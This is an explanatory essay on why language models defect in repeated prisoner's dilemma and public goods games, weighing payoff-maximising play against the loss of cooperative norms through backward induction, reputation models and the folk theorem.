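# Defection by language models in repeated games: rational play or lost cooperative norms

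## Repeated dilemmas and the two explanations of defection

The prisoner's dilemma is a two-player game in which each player does better by acting selfishly, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off if they both act selfishly than if neither does. It is usually credited to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the Rand Corporation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), they had two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row in 1950. Albert Tucker supplied the story behind the name, in which a prosecutor invites each of two prisoners, held in separate cells, to confess against the other. The game has since become the standard model of cooperation between parties whose interests partly conflict.

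Researchers have put language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, into the same game, partly because firms have begun to let them negotiate and buy on people's behalf. Several groups find that newer models, especially those that reason at length before answering, cooperate less than earlier chat models did. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, describe this as the trend in recent work, and Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, found that reasoning models also contribute less to a common pool. How worrying this is depends on why the models defect. They may defect because it earns more in the games they were playing, or because training has worn away a cooperative norm that earlier models followed.

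### A single round

Both players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Four payoffs define the game: T (the temptation) for defecting on a cooperator, R (the reward) for mutual cooperation, P (the punishment) for mutual defection, and S (the sucker's payoff) for cooperating with a defector. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when T > R > P > S. Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments of the 1980s made the values 5, 3, 1 and 0 standard, and many experiments on language models use them. In each cell of the table below, the player's own points come first.

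| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Player defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the partner cooperates, a player scores 5 points by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If the partner defects, the player scores 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defection is better in both cases, so game theorists say that it strictly dominates cooperation. A player can work this out from their own payoffs without guessing what the partner will do. But two players who both defect score 2 points between them, when they could have scored 6 by cooperating. With these payoffs, steady cooperation also beats taking turns at exploiting each other, which would average 2.5 points a round for each player.

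The public goods game extends the dilemma to a group. Each player decides whether to contribute to a common pool, which is multiplied by some factor and divided equally among all players, whether or not they contributed. In Li and Shirado's version, four players share a pool that doubles, so each point contributed gives the group two points but returns only half a point to the contributor.

### What repetition adds

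When the same two players meet repeatedly, today's choice can affect what the partner does tomorrow. A defection that gains 2 points now may lose more than 2 later. The dominance argument is therefore no longer enough to show that defection is rational, and we have to judge the player's strategy, a plan that specifies a move for every history the player might face.

Many well-known strategies depend only on the previous round, so each can be defined by its opening move and its reply to each of that round's four possible outcomes. Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, use this form to compare models with the classic strategies. In the table, C stands for cooperate and D for defect.

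| Strategy | Opening move | After both cooperated | After only the partner defected | After only the player defected | After both defected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | C | C | C | C | C |
| Always defect | D | D | D | D | D |
| Tit-for-tat | C | C | D | C | D |
| Grim trigger | C | C | D | D | D |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | C | C | D | D | C |
| Forgiver | C | C | D | C | C |

Tit-for-tat copies the partner's last move. Grim trigger cooperates until the partner defects, then always defects. Win-stay, lose-shift repeats its last move after earning 5 or 3 and changes it after earning 1 or 0. Forgiver plays like tit-for-tat, except that it cooperates after mutual defection.

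The differences show up once something goes wrong. Let two tit-for-tat players cooperate until one of them defects by accident. The other retaliates, the first retaliates in turn, and they alternate from then on, averaging 2.5 points each instead of 3. Two grim-trigger players never cooperate again. Two players using win-stay, lose-shift defect together for one round and then go back to cooperating. (Two Forgivers fall into the same alternation as tit-for-tat, since neither ever meets the mutual defection that would reset them.)

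Forgiveness can make a strategy exploitable, though, meaning that a partner can gain by defecting at the strategy's expense without losing the gain to later retaliation. A partner who always defects against Forgiver, or against win-stay, lose-shift, collects 5, 1, 5, 1 and so on. That averages 3 points a round, the same as mutual cooperation, while the forgiving player averages half a point. Always cooperate does worse still and gives the defector 5 points every round.

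### Three kinds of horizon

How much weight players should give to future rounds depends on what they know about the game's length. With a known horizon, they know which round is the last. With an indefinite horizon, the game continues after each round with a stated probability, δ. With an unstated horizon, they are told nothing definite about the length.

Pal and colleagues used all three, with only slight differences in the wording of their prompts. One version includes the sentence "The interaction lasts 10 rounds". Another instead gives a probability w, equal to 1 − δ, that the game ends after each round, so the game lasts a hundred rounds on average when w is 0.01 and two when w is 0.5. The baseline prompt mentions only "several rounds".

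Nothing done in a known last round can affect later play, so that round is effectively a single-round dilemma. The same reasoning may then spread to earlier rounds. An indefinite horizon removes the known endpoint where this reasoning starts. A model's play is harder to judge when the horizon is unstated, because the right move depends on what the model could reasonably expect. Two players told to expect "several" rounds can both play sensibly but differently if one takes that to mean four and the other a hundred. Experimenters sometimes leave the horizon vague on purpose. Li and Shirado told their models only that future interactions were uncertain, to keep the familiar last-round collapse in cooperation out of their data.

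### Best responses and equilibria

A best response is a strategy that earns at least as much as any other against a given partner strategy. In a ten-round game against tit-for-tat, where the number of rounds is known, always defecting earns 14 points (one 5 and nine 1s) and always cooperating earns 30. The best response is to cooperate for nine rounds and defect in the tenth, which earns 32. Against a partner who always cooperates, the best response is to defect from the start. No strategy is best against every partner, so we can't tell from the number of defections alone whether a model played well. Play is payoff-correct when it is a best response in total points, either to the partner's actual strategy or to what the player could reasonably expect of it. These two standards can differ when a partner behaves oddly.

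The always-defector who earned 14 when 32 was available illustrates myopic play, which means choosing the action with the higher payoff this round while ignoring its effect on the partner's later choices. Such play is a miscalculation, though it can look like hard-headed reasoning.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which each strategy is a best response to the others. Two players who always defect are in equilibrium, since a player who switched to cooperation in any round would get 0 instead of 1 and gain nothing later. Two tit-for-tat players are also in equilibrium if the game is likely enough to continue. Repetition thus allows cooperative equilibria as well as mutual defection, and the theory alone does not determine which one players will reach.

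Subgame-perfect equilibrium is a stricter standard, under which the strategies must be best responses to one another after every possible history, including histories that never occur. Always defect meets this standard, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that tit-for-tat in general does not. If one tit-for-tat player did defect, the other would do better to overlook it than to retaliate, because retaliation starts the alternation that averages 2.5. The stricter standard matters for language models because an experimenter can put any history into a prompt and test what a model would do in situations that its own play would never have produced.

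### Two kinds of model

An instruction-tuned model is a text predictor that developers have trained to follow instructions and match human preferences. It answers without deliberating at length first. A reasoning model gets further training, usually by reinforcement learning (which strengthens outputs that earn a reward), and writes out extended reasoning before it answers. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, de Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026) classify GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 2.0 Flash as non-reasoning models and GPT-5.2, Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3 as reasoning models. They warn that the two groups also differ in training data, size, safety tuning and the use of human feedback. Reasoning may therefore account for only part of any difference between these two generations of models.

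Comparing the same model with and without reasoning isolates the effect of reasoning better than comparing different models, but the evidence from such comparisons is mixed. In Li and Shirado's single-round prisoner's dilemma, Claude 3.7 Sonnet cooperated in 100 of 100 trials without extended thinking and 96 with it. Cooperation was much lower in the reasoning model o1 than in GPT-4o, at 16 trials versus 95, but those models differ in more than reasoning. The small drop for Claude suggests that reasoning itself has little effect, yet prompting GPT-4o to work through a public goods decision in steps cut its cooperation sharply.

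Some evidence suggests that reasoning models pay more attention to the partner. *SODE* (2026) compares play against a generous partner and an extortionate one, who cooperates just often enough to keep the other side cooperating while taking the larger share. The reasoning models adapted moderately, while the instruction-tuned models hardly adapted. This can't be true of instruction-tuned models in general, however, because de Melo and colleagues found that the older chat models they tested responded strongly to much the same contrast.

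### Two explanations, and plain error

"Rational" here means only getting as many of the stated points for oneself as possible. This definition assumes that the model's purpose is to maximize its own points, which needs to be examined separately.

On the first explanation, newer models defect because defection earns more, given what the prompt states and what they can expect of the partner. If so, their play should move with the incentives:

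- Horizon: cooperation should fall in a known last round, and should weaken as the stopping probability rises.
- Payoffs: it should weaken as the gain from defecting grows. Pal and colleagues expect a steady decline in both this case and the previous one, with no jumps back up.
- Partner: a points-maximiser should defect against a partner who always defects and also against one who always cooperates, and should cooperate with tit-for-tat while enough of the game remains.

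Of these partners, the unconditional cooperator best distinguishes the two explanations, because a points-maximiser should defect against it, while a player following a cooperative norm should keep cooperating. Withdrawing cooperation from a defector is much weaker evidence, since a player who still follows a cooperative norm would do that too.

The other explanation is that training has weakened a cooperative norm between earlier and newer models. A cooperative norm is a rule of cooperation that an agent follows provided it expects others to follow it and to think it ought to be followed. If the norm has weakened, newer models should cooperate less than earlier ones when incentives and expectations are the same. A newer model that defects because it expects its partner to defect may still have the norm and differ only in what it expects, so a fair test has to ask models what they expect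 as well as what they choose.

In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) leans towards this second explanation. He suggests that larger models have more capacity to represent the cooperative norms in their training text, while successive changes to training shift the balance between cooperative and competitive aims. In his results, cooperation did not decline uniformly, since it fell across OpenAI's generations of small models but rose across Google's. The models also knew that his prisoner's dilemma would last ten rounds. By the standard theoretical argument, it is then rational to defect in every round, so a low cooperation score fits either explanation.

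Both explanations can be true at once. In a single-round dilemma, o1's defections maximized its payoff, because defection dominates. GPT-4o faced the same payoffs and nearly always cooperated, so the difference between the models came from something other than the incentives. The first explanation concerns whether defection gives the higher payoff, and the second concerns whether the model has lost a norm that used to prevent it, so evidence for the first is not evidence against the second.

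Some defection reflects neither rational play nor a lost norm. A model may misread the payoffs, lose track of the rounds or copy its partner without checking whether copying helps. The harmony game can help detect such errors. It looks like a prisoner's dilemma, but its payoffs make cooperation the dominant choice, for example if the values are swapped so that R is 5, T is 3, S is 1 and P is 0. A player who defects in this game earns fewer points whatever the partner does, and no sensible norm recommends defecting. De Melo and colleagues found that their non-reasoning models cooperated only about 60 per cent of the time in this game, often giving matching the other side as their reason, while the reasoning models cooperated every time. The sample was small, with one game per condition for each reasoning model. Still, the result counts against assuming that the older models' cooperation reflected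 a norm. If a model matches its partner even where matching loses points, its cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma may also have been partly matching, and a later model that stops matching has not necessarily lost a norm.

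## When the last round is known: what backward induction does and does not justify

Backward induction solves a game by starting from the end. In a prisoner's dilemma that both players know will last ten rounds, they work out what will happen in round 10, use that to work out round 9, and so on back to round 1. The result is defection in every round, which people often take as proof that a rational player defects from the start.

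That conclusion runs together three claims:

- Defecting in the last round is best whatever one believes about the partner.
- In every Nash equilibrium of the game, both players defect in every round they actually play.
- A rational player should therefore defect from round 1.

The claims about the last round and about equilibrium both have short proofs. The advice to defect from round 1 requires an additional assumption about what the player believes, and a player who follows it against some partners can miss more than half of the available points.

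### What has a proof

Nothing comes after round 10, so the dominance argument for a single round applies there unchanged. It holds whatever the partner does, so the player doesn't need to assume the partner is rational.

To prove the claim about equilibrium, suppose there were a Nash equilibrium in which a player sometimes cooperates. Take the last round in which cooperation has any chance of happening. A player who cooperates there could instead defect in that round and every later one. In that round, the player gains 2 points by defecting if the partner cooperates and 1 if the partner defects. The player loses nothing in later rounds, because both players would have defected and earned 1 point a round anyway, and a player who always defects earns at least 1 a round whatever the partner does. Switching to defection therefore raises the player's total, so the original strategy was not a best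 response, which contradicts the assumption of equilibrium.

The proof also covers players who randomise. According to *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, the result extends to correlated equilibria, in which the players can base their choices on a shared random signal.

When the last round is known, Nash equilibrium requires defection only in rounds that the players reach. Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982) point out in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* that a Nash equilibrium may include plans to cooperate after histories that never occur. For example, a player might plan to always defect, except to cooperate in round 10 if their partner cooperated in each of the first five rounds. The partner would have to give up 5 points to gain 4, so both defect throughout. Subgame-perfect equilibrium rules out such plans because cooperating in round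 10 is never a best response. So if an experimenter writes five cooperative moves by the partner into a prompt and a language model then cooperates in round 10, the model has departed from subgame perfection, but not necessarily from Nash equilibrium.

Neither proof shows that defecting from round 1 is a good reply to the partner a player actually has. Constant defection may do badly against a partner who is not playing an equilibrium strategy.

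### Ten rounds, worked through

The best reply to tit-for-tat, for example, is to cooperate in every round but the last, which earns 32 points, while always defecting earns only 14. A player who switches to permanent defection before round 10 loses 2 points for each round earlier they switch, so switching in round 9 earns 30, switching in round 8 earns 28, and so on down to 14 for defecting from round 1.

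Now suppose that the partner plays grim trigger but also plans to defect in round 10 regardless. Waiting until round 10 to defect earns 28 (nine 3s and a 1), while defecting from round 9 earns 30 (eight 3s, a 5 and a 1). Defecting one round before the partner therefore earns more, and a partner who foresees this will want to defect one round earlier still. The table traces this process backward. In each row, the partner plays grim trigger until the round shown and defects from then on.

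| Partner's first planned defection | Best round to start defecting | Points from doing so | Points from waiting as long as the partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 10 | 32 | 30 |
| Round 10 | 9 | 30 | 28 |
| Round 9 | 8 | 28 | 26 |
| Round 5 | 4 | 20 | 18 |
| Round 2 | 1 | 14 | 12 |
| Round 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 |

A player gains 2 points by switching to defection one round before the other, until there are no earlier rounds left. When both players reason this way, they end up with 10 points each, instead of the 28 each they would have had if both had waited until round 10. Lindgren and Verendel (2013) use the same family of strategies in *Evolutionary Exploration of the Finitely Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* and observe that no fixed rule for when to switch can be optimal, because a strategy that switches one round sooner would beat it.

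The table also shows how much players must expect of each other for cooperation to unravel. Defecting in round 9 makes sense if one expects the partner to defect in round 10 whatever happens, as any points-maximiser would. Defecting in round 8 makes sense if one expects the partner to defect in round 9, which requires the partner to expect one's own defection in round 10. Each earlier round adds another layer of expectation, so defecting in round 1 requires nine. If only some of these layers hold, defecting from the start is a mistake. Against a partner who will wait until round 10 to defect, it earns 14 points when 30 were available.

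A player who doesn't know which partner they have can still do the sum. Suppose that a share p of partners play tit-for-tat and the rest always defect. One sensible plan is to open with cooperation, then copy the partner, then defect in round 10. It earns 32 against tit-for-tat and 9 against a defector, while always defecting earns 14 and 10. Cooperating first is better when

32p + 9(1 − p) > 14p + 10(1 − p),

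which simplifies to p > 1/19, or a little over 5 per cent. The opening move risks 1 point to gain 18. In a game of N rounds the threshold is 1/(2N − 1), so it is a third for two rounds and about half a per cent for a hundred. It barely moves if the cooperative partners are wilier than tit-for-tat. If they too plan to defect in round 10, the player should start in round 9, and the threshold becomes 1/17.

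Rosenthal (1981), in *Games of Perfect Information, Predatory Pricing and the Chain-Store Paradox*, recommended roughly this approach for games in which players move in turn. He thought a player should assign probabilities to all the later choices in the game and then work backwards, as in a decision problem with only one decision-maker. This is still backward induction, but it starts from what the player expects others to do and doesn't require assuming that everyone else is reasoning to an equilibrium. A player who reasons this way can find it best to cooperate for nine rounds.

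Defecting from round 1 can also be rational without backward induction, when the partner's moves don't depend on the player's own. Wang and Lin (2019) prove in *Pure Strategy Best Responses to Mixed Strategies in Repeated Games* that, in infinitely repeated games, always defecting is a best response to a partner who cooperates with the same probability after every outcome, such as one who flips a coin each round. The same reasoning applies to a ten-round game, because each round is a single-round dilemma when the player's choice can't affect the partner's later moves.

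### How a small doubt can sustain cooperation

The 1/19 threshold assumes that partners follow fixed strategies. A points-maximising partner might behave differently, perhaps by pretending to be a tit-for-tat player for as long as that earned more points. Kreps and colleagues analysed this possibility to explain why people in many experiments cooperate for much of a game of known length, while still assuming that players are rational and selfish.

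In their model, one player, Column, is almost sure that the other, Row, is an ordinary points-maximiser, but allows a small probability, q, that Row can only play tit-for-tat. They solve for a sequential equilibrium, in which each player acts optimally at every point given their current beliefs and updates those beliefs by Bayes' rule wherever the rule applies. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, mutual defection pays 1 a round, and all gains are measured against that.

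1. If it ever becomes common knowledge that Row is a points-maximiser (both know it, both know that both know it, and so on), the usual unravelling takes over and both players defect to the end.
2. If Column defects, a points-maximising Row defects in the next round. Tit-for-tat would retaliate, so a Row who didn't would give the game away.
3. Column can always cooperate until Row defects and then defect for good. If Row is the tit-for-tat player this gains 2 points a round, and if not it loses at most 1 point in total. With n rounds left, Column can therefore expect to gain at least 2qn − 1. If Column has just defected, Column must first sit through Row's retaliation, and the figure drops to 2q(n − 1) − 2.
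4. Row can do nearly as well by imitating tit-for-tat, because a tit-for-tat player never finishes more than 5 points behind the partner. That gives Row an expected gain of at least 2q(n − 1) − 7.
5. Row now compares two options. Defecting on a cooperative Column gains 4 points at once and nothing afterwards, since it reveals what Row is. Cooperating loses at most 1 point now and preserves the expected gain from the rounds that remain. Cooperating is better whenever more than 6/q + 2 rounds are left, so until then Row plays exactly as a tit-for-tat player would.
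6. For most of the game, then, Column faces tit-for-tat whichever kind of player Row is, and defecting against tit-for-tat loses points except near the end. The total number of rounds in which anybody defects has an upper limit that depends on q but not on the length of the game.

If we exclude the resulting equilibria that are worse for both players than another equilibrium, neither player defects while more than 6/q + 3 rounds remain. When q is one in ten, defection can occur only in the last 63 rounds of a thousand-round game.

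For a ten-round game the theorem promises very little. Step 5 has no force in ten rounds unless q is above three quarters, and nobody would call that a small doubt. Kreps and colleagues say themselves that the limits are loose. In an example with slightly different payoffs, where Column is certain that Row plays tit-for-tat, their formula still allows defection in the last ten rounds, when only the last should see any. So the theorem doesn't establish that rational players would cooperate in ten rounds, and it doesn't rule this out either. The 1/19 calculation suggests that much smaller doubts could be enough, but it leaves out a strategic partner's temptation to defect early. (With human players, Andreoni and Miller, in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, tested the reputation model directly and judged that it seemed to predict play well.)

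Doubt on Row's side can also sustain cooperation. Suppose Column knows that Row is a points-maximiser, but Row isn't sure that Column knows. Row will still imitate tit-for-tat in the hope of deceiving Column, and Column will act as if deceived, because both of them earn more that way. Kreps and colleagues extend this to further layers of uncertainty about what each player knows of the other's knowledge. Cooperation until near the end stays rational as long as it isn't common knowledge that Row is a points-maximiser.

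The result depends on what the players are unsure about. In a second version of the model, each player thinks there is a small chance that the other enjoys mutual cooperation. If only one of them has this doubt, both defect throughout. If both have it, long cooperation is an equilibrium, but so is constant defection. In the tit-for-tat version, constant defection is not an equilibrium if the game is long enough, because a tit-for-tat partner responds to cooperation even when neither side expected any.

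*Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* shows that cooperation is also possible in equilibrium when there is even a very small departure from common knowledge of the number of rounds. This matters for experiments with language models because telling one model the length of the game doesn't establish that its partner has the same information, let alone that each knows the other has it.

### What to make of a move that no rational player would make

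In the reputation model, backward induction remains valid, but the players have different information. Other critics think the induction itself is flawed, and their dispute dates back to a game Reinhard Selten published in 1978.

A chain store has branches in twenty towns. In each town in turn, a local rival decides whether to open a competing shop. The chain earns 5 in a town where the rival stays out, 2 where it shares the market with the newcomer and 0 where it starts a price war. The rival gets 1, 2 and 0 in the same cases. In the twentieth town a price war can't deter anybody else, so the chain shares the market. The nineteenth rival foresees this and knows that a price war would deter nobody there either, so it enters too. The same reasoning applies all the way back to the first town. The chain earns 40 in total. If it had fought the first three entrants and deterred the other seventeen,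 it would have earned 85. Selten called this a paradox because he expected well-informed players to ignore the theory and fight. He attributed that to limits on human rationality.

Pettit and Sugden (1989), in *The Backward Induction Paradox*, held that the players have no right to assume that a partner who sees one of them cooperate would still believe that both will be rational in later rounds. The case for defecting in round 1 depends on that assumption. To show that a player should defect, we have to say what would happen if they cooperated instead, and the standard answer is that the partner would go on defecting because the partner would still hold this belief. But the partner would have just seen a move that, according to the same argument, no rational player makes.

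There are several things the partner might think on seeing an unexpected cooperation:

- The cooperator made a slip and will defect from now on.
- The cooperator plays tit-for-tat.
- The cooperator is a points-maximiser who is pretending to play tit-for-tat.
- The cooperator always cooperates, whatever happens.

If the cooperative move was a slip, the partner should keep defecting, because the other player will defect from then on regardless. The partner should also keep defecting if the other player will cooperate no matter what. In the other two cases, the partner should cooperate until close to the end. The case for defecting in round 1 depends on which of these explanations the partner believes, and backward induction gives no basis for choosing among them.

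Robert Aumann defended backward induction in *Backward induction and common knowledge of rationality* (1995) by proving that players follow the backward-induction path if their rationality is common knowledge. The theorem covers games of perfect information, in which players move one at a time and see every earlier move. Players in a prisoner's dilemma round move simultaneously, so the theorem doesn't apply directly, and much of the argument since has been about Rosenthal's centipede game.

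*On the Centipede Game* (Aumann, 1998) analyses a version in which Ann and Bob take turns to stop the game or let it continue. If Ann stops immediately, she gets 2 and Bob gets 1. If she continues and Bob stops, she gets 1 and he gets 4. If he continues and she stops, she gets 4 and he gets 3. The payoffs keep rising in this pattern, so both gain from a long game, but each would like to stop just before the other does. By backward induction, Ann stops at her first move.

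Critics replied that the proof relies on what the players would do if Ann continued, and that if she did continue, rationality would no longer be common knowledge. Aumann thought this objection unsound, and for the centipede he found a proof that avoids it. The proof assumes common knowledge at the start that both players will choose rationally wherever they actually have to choose. Suppose the last point that play could reach under this assumption is a turn of Ann's after her first. Bob moved just before, knowing that play would go no further, so he would have earned more by stopping. That contradicts his rationality. The same reasoning rules out every point except Ann's first move, because no one moves before it.

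The argument is valid, but its premise is very strong. Aumann uses "knowledge" to mean absolute certainty, which is stronger than belief with probability 1. The premise also describes the players before the game starts, so a player who has just seen the premise fail can't use the conclusion to decide what to do next.

Binmore's main complaint in *Rationality and Backward Induction* is that a theory can't show that staying on the predicted path is rational if it doesn't cover what would happen off that path. A rational player stays on the path because of what they think would happen if they left it. If leaving it would be irrational, other players would be foolish to ignore that evidence of irrationality when they decide how to respond. Binmore also described an equilibrium of a three-move centipede game in which the second player would continue with probability 1/3 if they got a turn. The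 first player still stops immediately, but would lose nothing on average by continuing, so stopping isn't the only rational choice.

Later work has narrowed the disagreement without ending it. In *Substantive rationality and backward induction* (2016), Halpern built a single framework in which both Aumann's theorem and Robert Stalnaker's proof of the opposite conclusion hold. Aumann and Stalnaker differ over how to read the phrase "if the player were to reach this point". Binmore himself allowed, in *Interpreting Knowledge in the Backward Induction Problem* (2012), that Aumann's claim can be justified under a suitable reinterpretation of "knowledge".

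Balkenborg and Winter's *A necessary and sufficient epistemic condition for playing backward induction* probably addresses the central question most directly. It shows that backward induction requires each player to know that the others will be rational at later points in the game, but not that they were rational at earlier ones. A player who has just seen an irrational move can therefore still apply backward induction, as long as they don't treat past moves as evidence about future ones. Baltag, Smets and Zvesper (2009), in *Keep "hoping" for rationality*, likewise recover backward induction for players who keep believing in one another's rationality whatever moves they see. *Decision-making and the backward induction argument* (1999) tries to use a weaker assumption, requiring only that the players do not positively believe they will be irrational later.

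So the dispute is about whether an unexpected move is evidence about later moves. A player could, without contradiction, treat every unexpected move as an isolated mistake, but this seems a poor policy against real opponents, human or machine, because an agent that opened with cooperation is surely more likely than others to be a conditional cooperator.

Even weak evidence that the partner will reciprocate can justify a return to cooperation. Suppose that the player defected in round 1 and the partner cooperated. Let r be the probability that the partner plays tit-for-tat, and suppose that otherwise the partner cooperated by mistake and will defect from now on. If the player keeps defecting, it earns 9 points over the remaining nine rounds in either case. To restore cooperation, the player has to cooperate in round 2, when a tit-for-tat partner retaliates, and again in round 3, when that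 partner returns to cooperating. If the partner does cooperate in round 3, the player continues to cooperate until it defects in round 10. If not, the player defects from round 4 on. This plan earns 26 points against tit-for-tat and 7 against the defector, so it has the higher expected payoff when r exceeds 2/19, about 11 per cent.

Lindgren and Verendel put players of this sort into a simulated population. Their "Convincers" cooperate in the first two rounds whatever the partner does, and their "Followers" defect first but switch to cooperation if the partner cooperated. Successful strategies spread, while a low, steady rate of mutation kept the others from dying out. The only Nash equilibria among these strategies involve constant defection, but for a large part of the payoff values tested, the population never settled there. Instead, cooperation repeatedly collapsed and recovered, even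 when mutations were very rare. The simulated agents don't reason, so the result can't settle a dispute about rationality, but it is a reason to doubt that players who learn from experience would end up at the equilibrium.

### Judging a language model's first defection

A language model might know that a game will last ten rounds, aim to score as many points as possible, and cooperate for some rounds before defecting in all the rest.

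Defecting in round 10 is justified whatever a model believes about its partner, because it gains 1 or 2 points whether the partner cooperates or defects. Cooperating until round 10 and then defecting is a best response to tit-for-tat and to grim trigger. Against a partner who also defects in round 10, this strategy earns 2 points less than the best response, but a player could reasonably fail to foresee that. Some Claude models cooperate in round 10, which a desire for points can't explain because cooperating then always earns fewer points than defecting.

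Defecting from round 9 instead of round 10 is a bet that the partner plans to defect in the last round. Against a conditional cooperator, it earns 30 points whatever the partner was planning. Waiting until round 10 to defect earns 32 if the partner would have cooperated to the end and 28 if not. Defecting early therefore has the higher expected score when, on a reasonable estimate, the chance of a planned last-round defection is above one half. A language model can easily defend it if it has good reason to think its partner is maximising points, but loses 2 points by it if it knows its partner is playing tit-for-tat.

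Defecting from round 1 is harder to assess. If both players do it, they have played as the equilibrium predicts, but that alone doesn't show that either chose well. The choice is right only for a player with certain beliefs about its partner, for example that fewer than one partner in nineteen plays tit-for-tat and the rest always defect, or that the partner ignores what it does. In Affonso's ten-round games, knowing the number of rounds is therefore not enough to make early defection the choice with the highest payoff. If the prompt describes the partner as tit-for-tat, defecting from round 1 scores 18 points less than the best available play. If it describes a partner who always defects, or always cooperates, defecting from round 1 is the best available play. If the prompt doesn't describe the partner, a language model that cites backward induction has given only part of a reason for defecting.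 It still has to explain why it expects the partner to follow the same reasoning, and to keep following it after an opening cooperation.

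## When the end is uncertain: what the folk theorem does and does not justify

With an indefinite horizon, backward induction has no last round to start from. If the game continues after every round with probability δ, the players are in the same position at the start of each round. When δ is 0.9, for example, they can expect ten more rounds, including the one about to start, no matter how many they have already played.

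The folk theorem proves that rational players can cooperate in equilibrium in games like this when the future matters enough. It doesn't prove that they will, although people often cite it as if it did. Constant defection is an equilibrium too, whatever the value of δ, and so are many arrangements in which one player does better than the other.

### What the theorem states

The name "folk theorem" dates from the 1950s, when game theorists knew the result but nobody had published it. It now covers a family of results. Rasmusen (1992) describes their shared idea as the claim that an infinitely repeated game has many equilibrium outcomes, and points out that the exact statement depends on the meanings of "many", "outcome" and "equilibrium".

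This section uses the version of the folk theorem in Fudenberg and Maskin's *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (1986), which requires three definitions.

- **Average payoff.** If a player scores g₁, g₂, g₃ and so on in successive rounds, the average is (1 − δ)(g₁ + δg₂ + δ²g₃ + …). Each round counts in proportion to the chance that the game gets that far. Multiplying by 1 − δ is the same as dividing by the expected number of rounds, so steady cooperation averages 3.
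- **Reservation value.** This is the lowest average to which a partner can hold a player who always replies as well as possible. In symbols, v* = min_b max_a g(a, b), where a is the player's move and b the partner's. In the prisoner's dilemma the partner does most harm by defecting, and the best reply then earns P, so v* is 1.
- **Feasible payoffs.** A pair of averages is feasible if the players can reach it by mixing the game's four outcomes in some proportion.

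For any feasible pair (v₁, v₂) in which both averages are above 1, the theorem guarantees that the repeated game has a subgame-perfect equilibrium with those averages whenever δ is close enough to 1. Fudenberg and Maskin proved this for all two-player games. With more than two players, the theorem needs a further condition, and public goods games have their own thresholds.

Fudenberg and Maskin used δ to measure patience. Hedges (2018), in *Backward Induction for Repeated Games*, notes that 1 − δ can also be the probability that the game ends after each round. The sum in brackets is then the player's expected total. This interpretation suits language models better, because a model asked to maximise its total points has no reason to prefer early points to late ones.

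For the prisoner's dilemma, a much simpler proof is enough. It uses the strategies that Friedman (1971) proposed in *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames*, in which the players follow the agreed pattern until somebody departs from it, and then play the single-round equilibrium forever. In general, this threat is milder than the worst punishment a partner could impose. In the prisoner's dilemma the two are equally severe, because the single-round equilibrium gives each player a payoff of 1, which is also the reservation value.

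### How likely the next round has to be

"Close enough to 1" is vague, but the prisoner's dilemma is simple enough to give exact figures. Suppose that both players use grim trigger and one of them considers defecting. Cooperating for ever has an expected total of R/(1 − δ). Defecting earns T now and P in every later round. Cooperation is at least as good when

R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ),

which rearranges to

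δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P) = (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

Defecting gains 2 points now and loses 2 in each later round, so cooperating scores at least as well once the expected number of later rounds is at least 1. That number is δ/(1 − δ), which reaches 1 when δ is 0.5.

No other threat can lower this threshold. A partner can't force a defector below 1 point a round, and grim trigger already keeps the defector at 1 point in every later round. Below 0.5, therefore, no equilibrium has both players cooperating in every round.

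Other kinds of cooperation can survive below that point, depending on the payoffs. In one of Fudenberg and Maskin's examples, constant defection is the only equilibrium when δ is under one half. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, however, two players can take turns exploiting each other if δ is at least 0.25. Each accepts 0 in one round to get 5 in the next, and both defect for good if either breaks the pattern. An experimenter who counts only mutual cooperation would miss this alternation.

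Grim trigger is also harsher than it needs to be when δ is well above 0.5. Fudenberg and Maskin's own proof for two players uses a punishment of limited length, after which play returns to normal. In the prisoner's dilemma this means that both players defect for k rounds and then cooperate again. The original defector gains 2 points and then loses 2 in each round of punishment that takes place, so the threat works if

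δ + δ² + … + δᵏ ≥ 1.

With these payoffs, three rounds of punishment are enough to deter a points-maximiser when δ is at least 0.54, and two are enough when it is at least 0.62. Win-stay, lose-shift punishes a defection with exactly one round of mutual defection, which isn't enough at any δ below 1.

Tit-for-tat needs a higher δ than grim trigger, because it lets a defector make peace. Against tit-for-tat, a player can defect once and then cooperate, which earns 5, 0, 3, 3 and so on instead of 3 in every round. The defection gains 2 points now and costs 3 in the next round if there is one, so it fails to pay only when 3δ ≥ 2. The same threshold applies to a player who keeps alternating between defection and cooperation. Alternating has an expected total of (T + δS)/(1 − δ²), and this is no better than steady cooperation when

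δ ≥ (T − R)/(R − S) = 2/3.

When δ is between 0.5 and 2/3, cooperation is stable between two grim-trigger players but not between two tit-for-tat players. At a δ of 0.6, a player facing tit-for-tat can expect a total of 7.5 points from steady cooperation, 6.5 from steady defection and about 7.8 from alternating between defection and cooperation. A language model that alternated in such a game would earn the highest expected total of the three, though its play might look erratic.

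When δ is above 2/3, tit-for-tat deters defection but still isn't subgame-perfect. A player deciding whether to retaliate or forgive faces the same comparison as a player deciding whether to defect first, so whenever δ is high enough to deter defection, forgiving is also better than retaliating.

### Permission is not prediction

Constant defection by both players is a subgame-perfect equilibrium at every δ. Making the game longer, or the future more certain, doesn't remove it.

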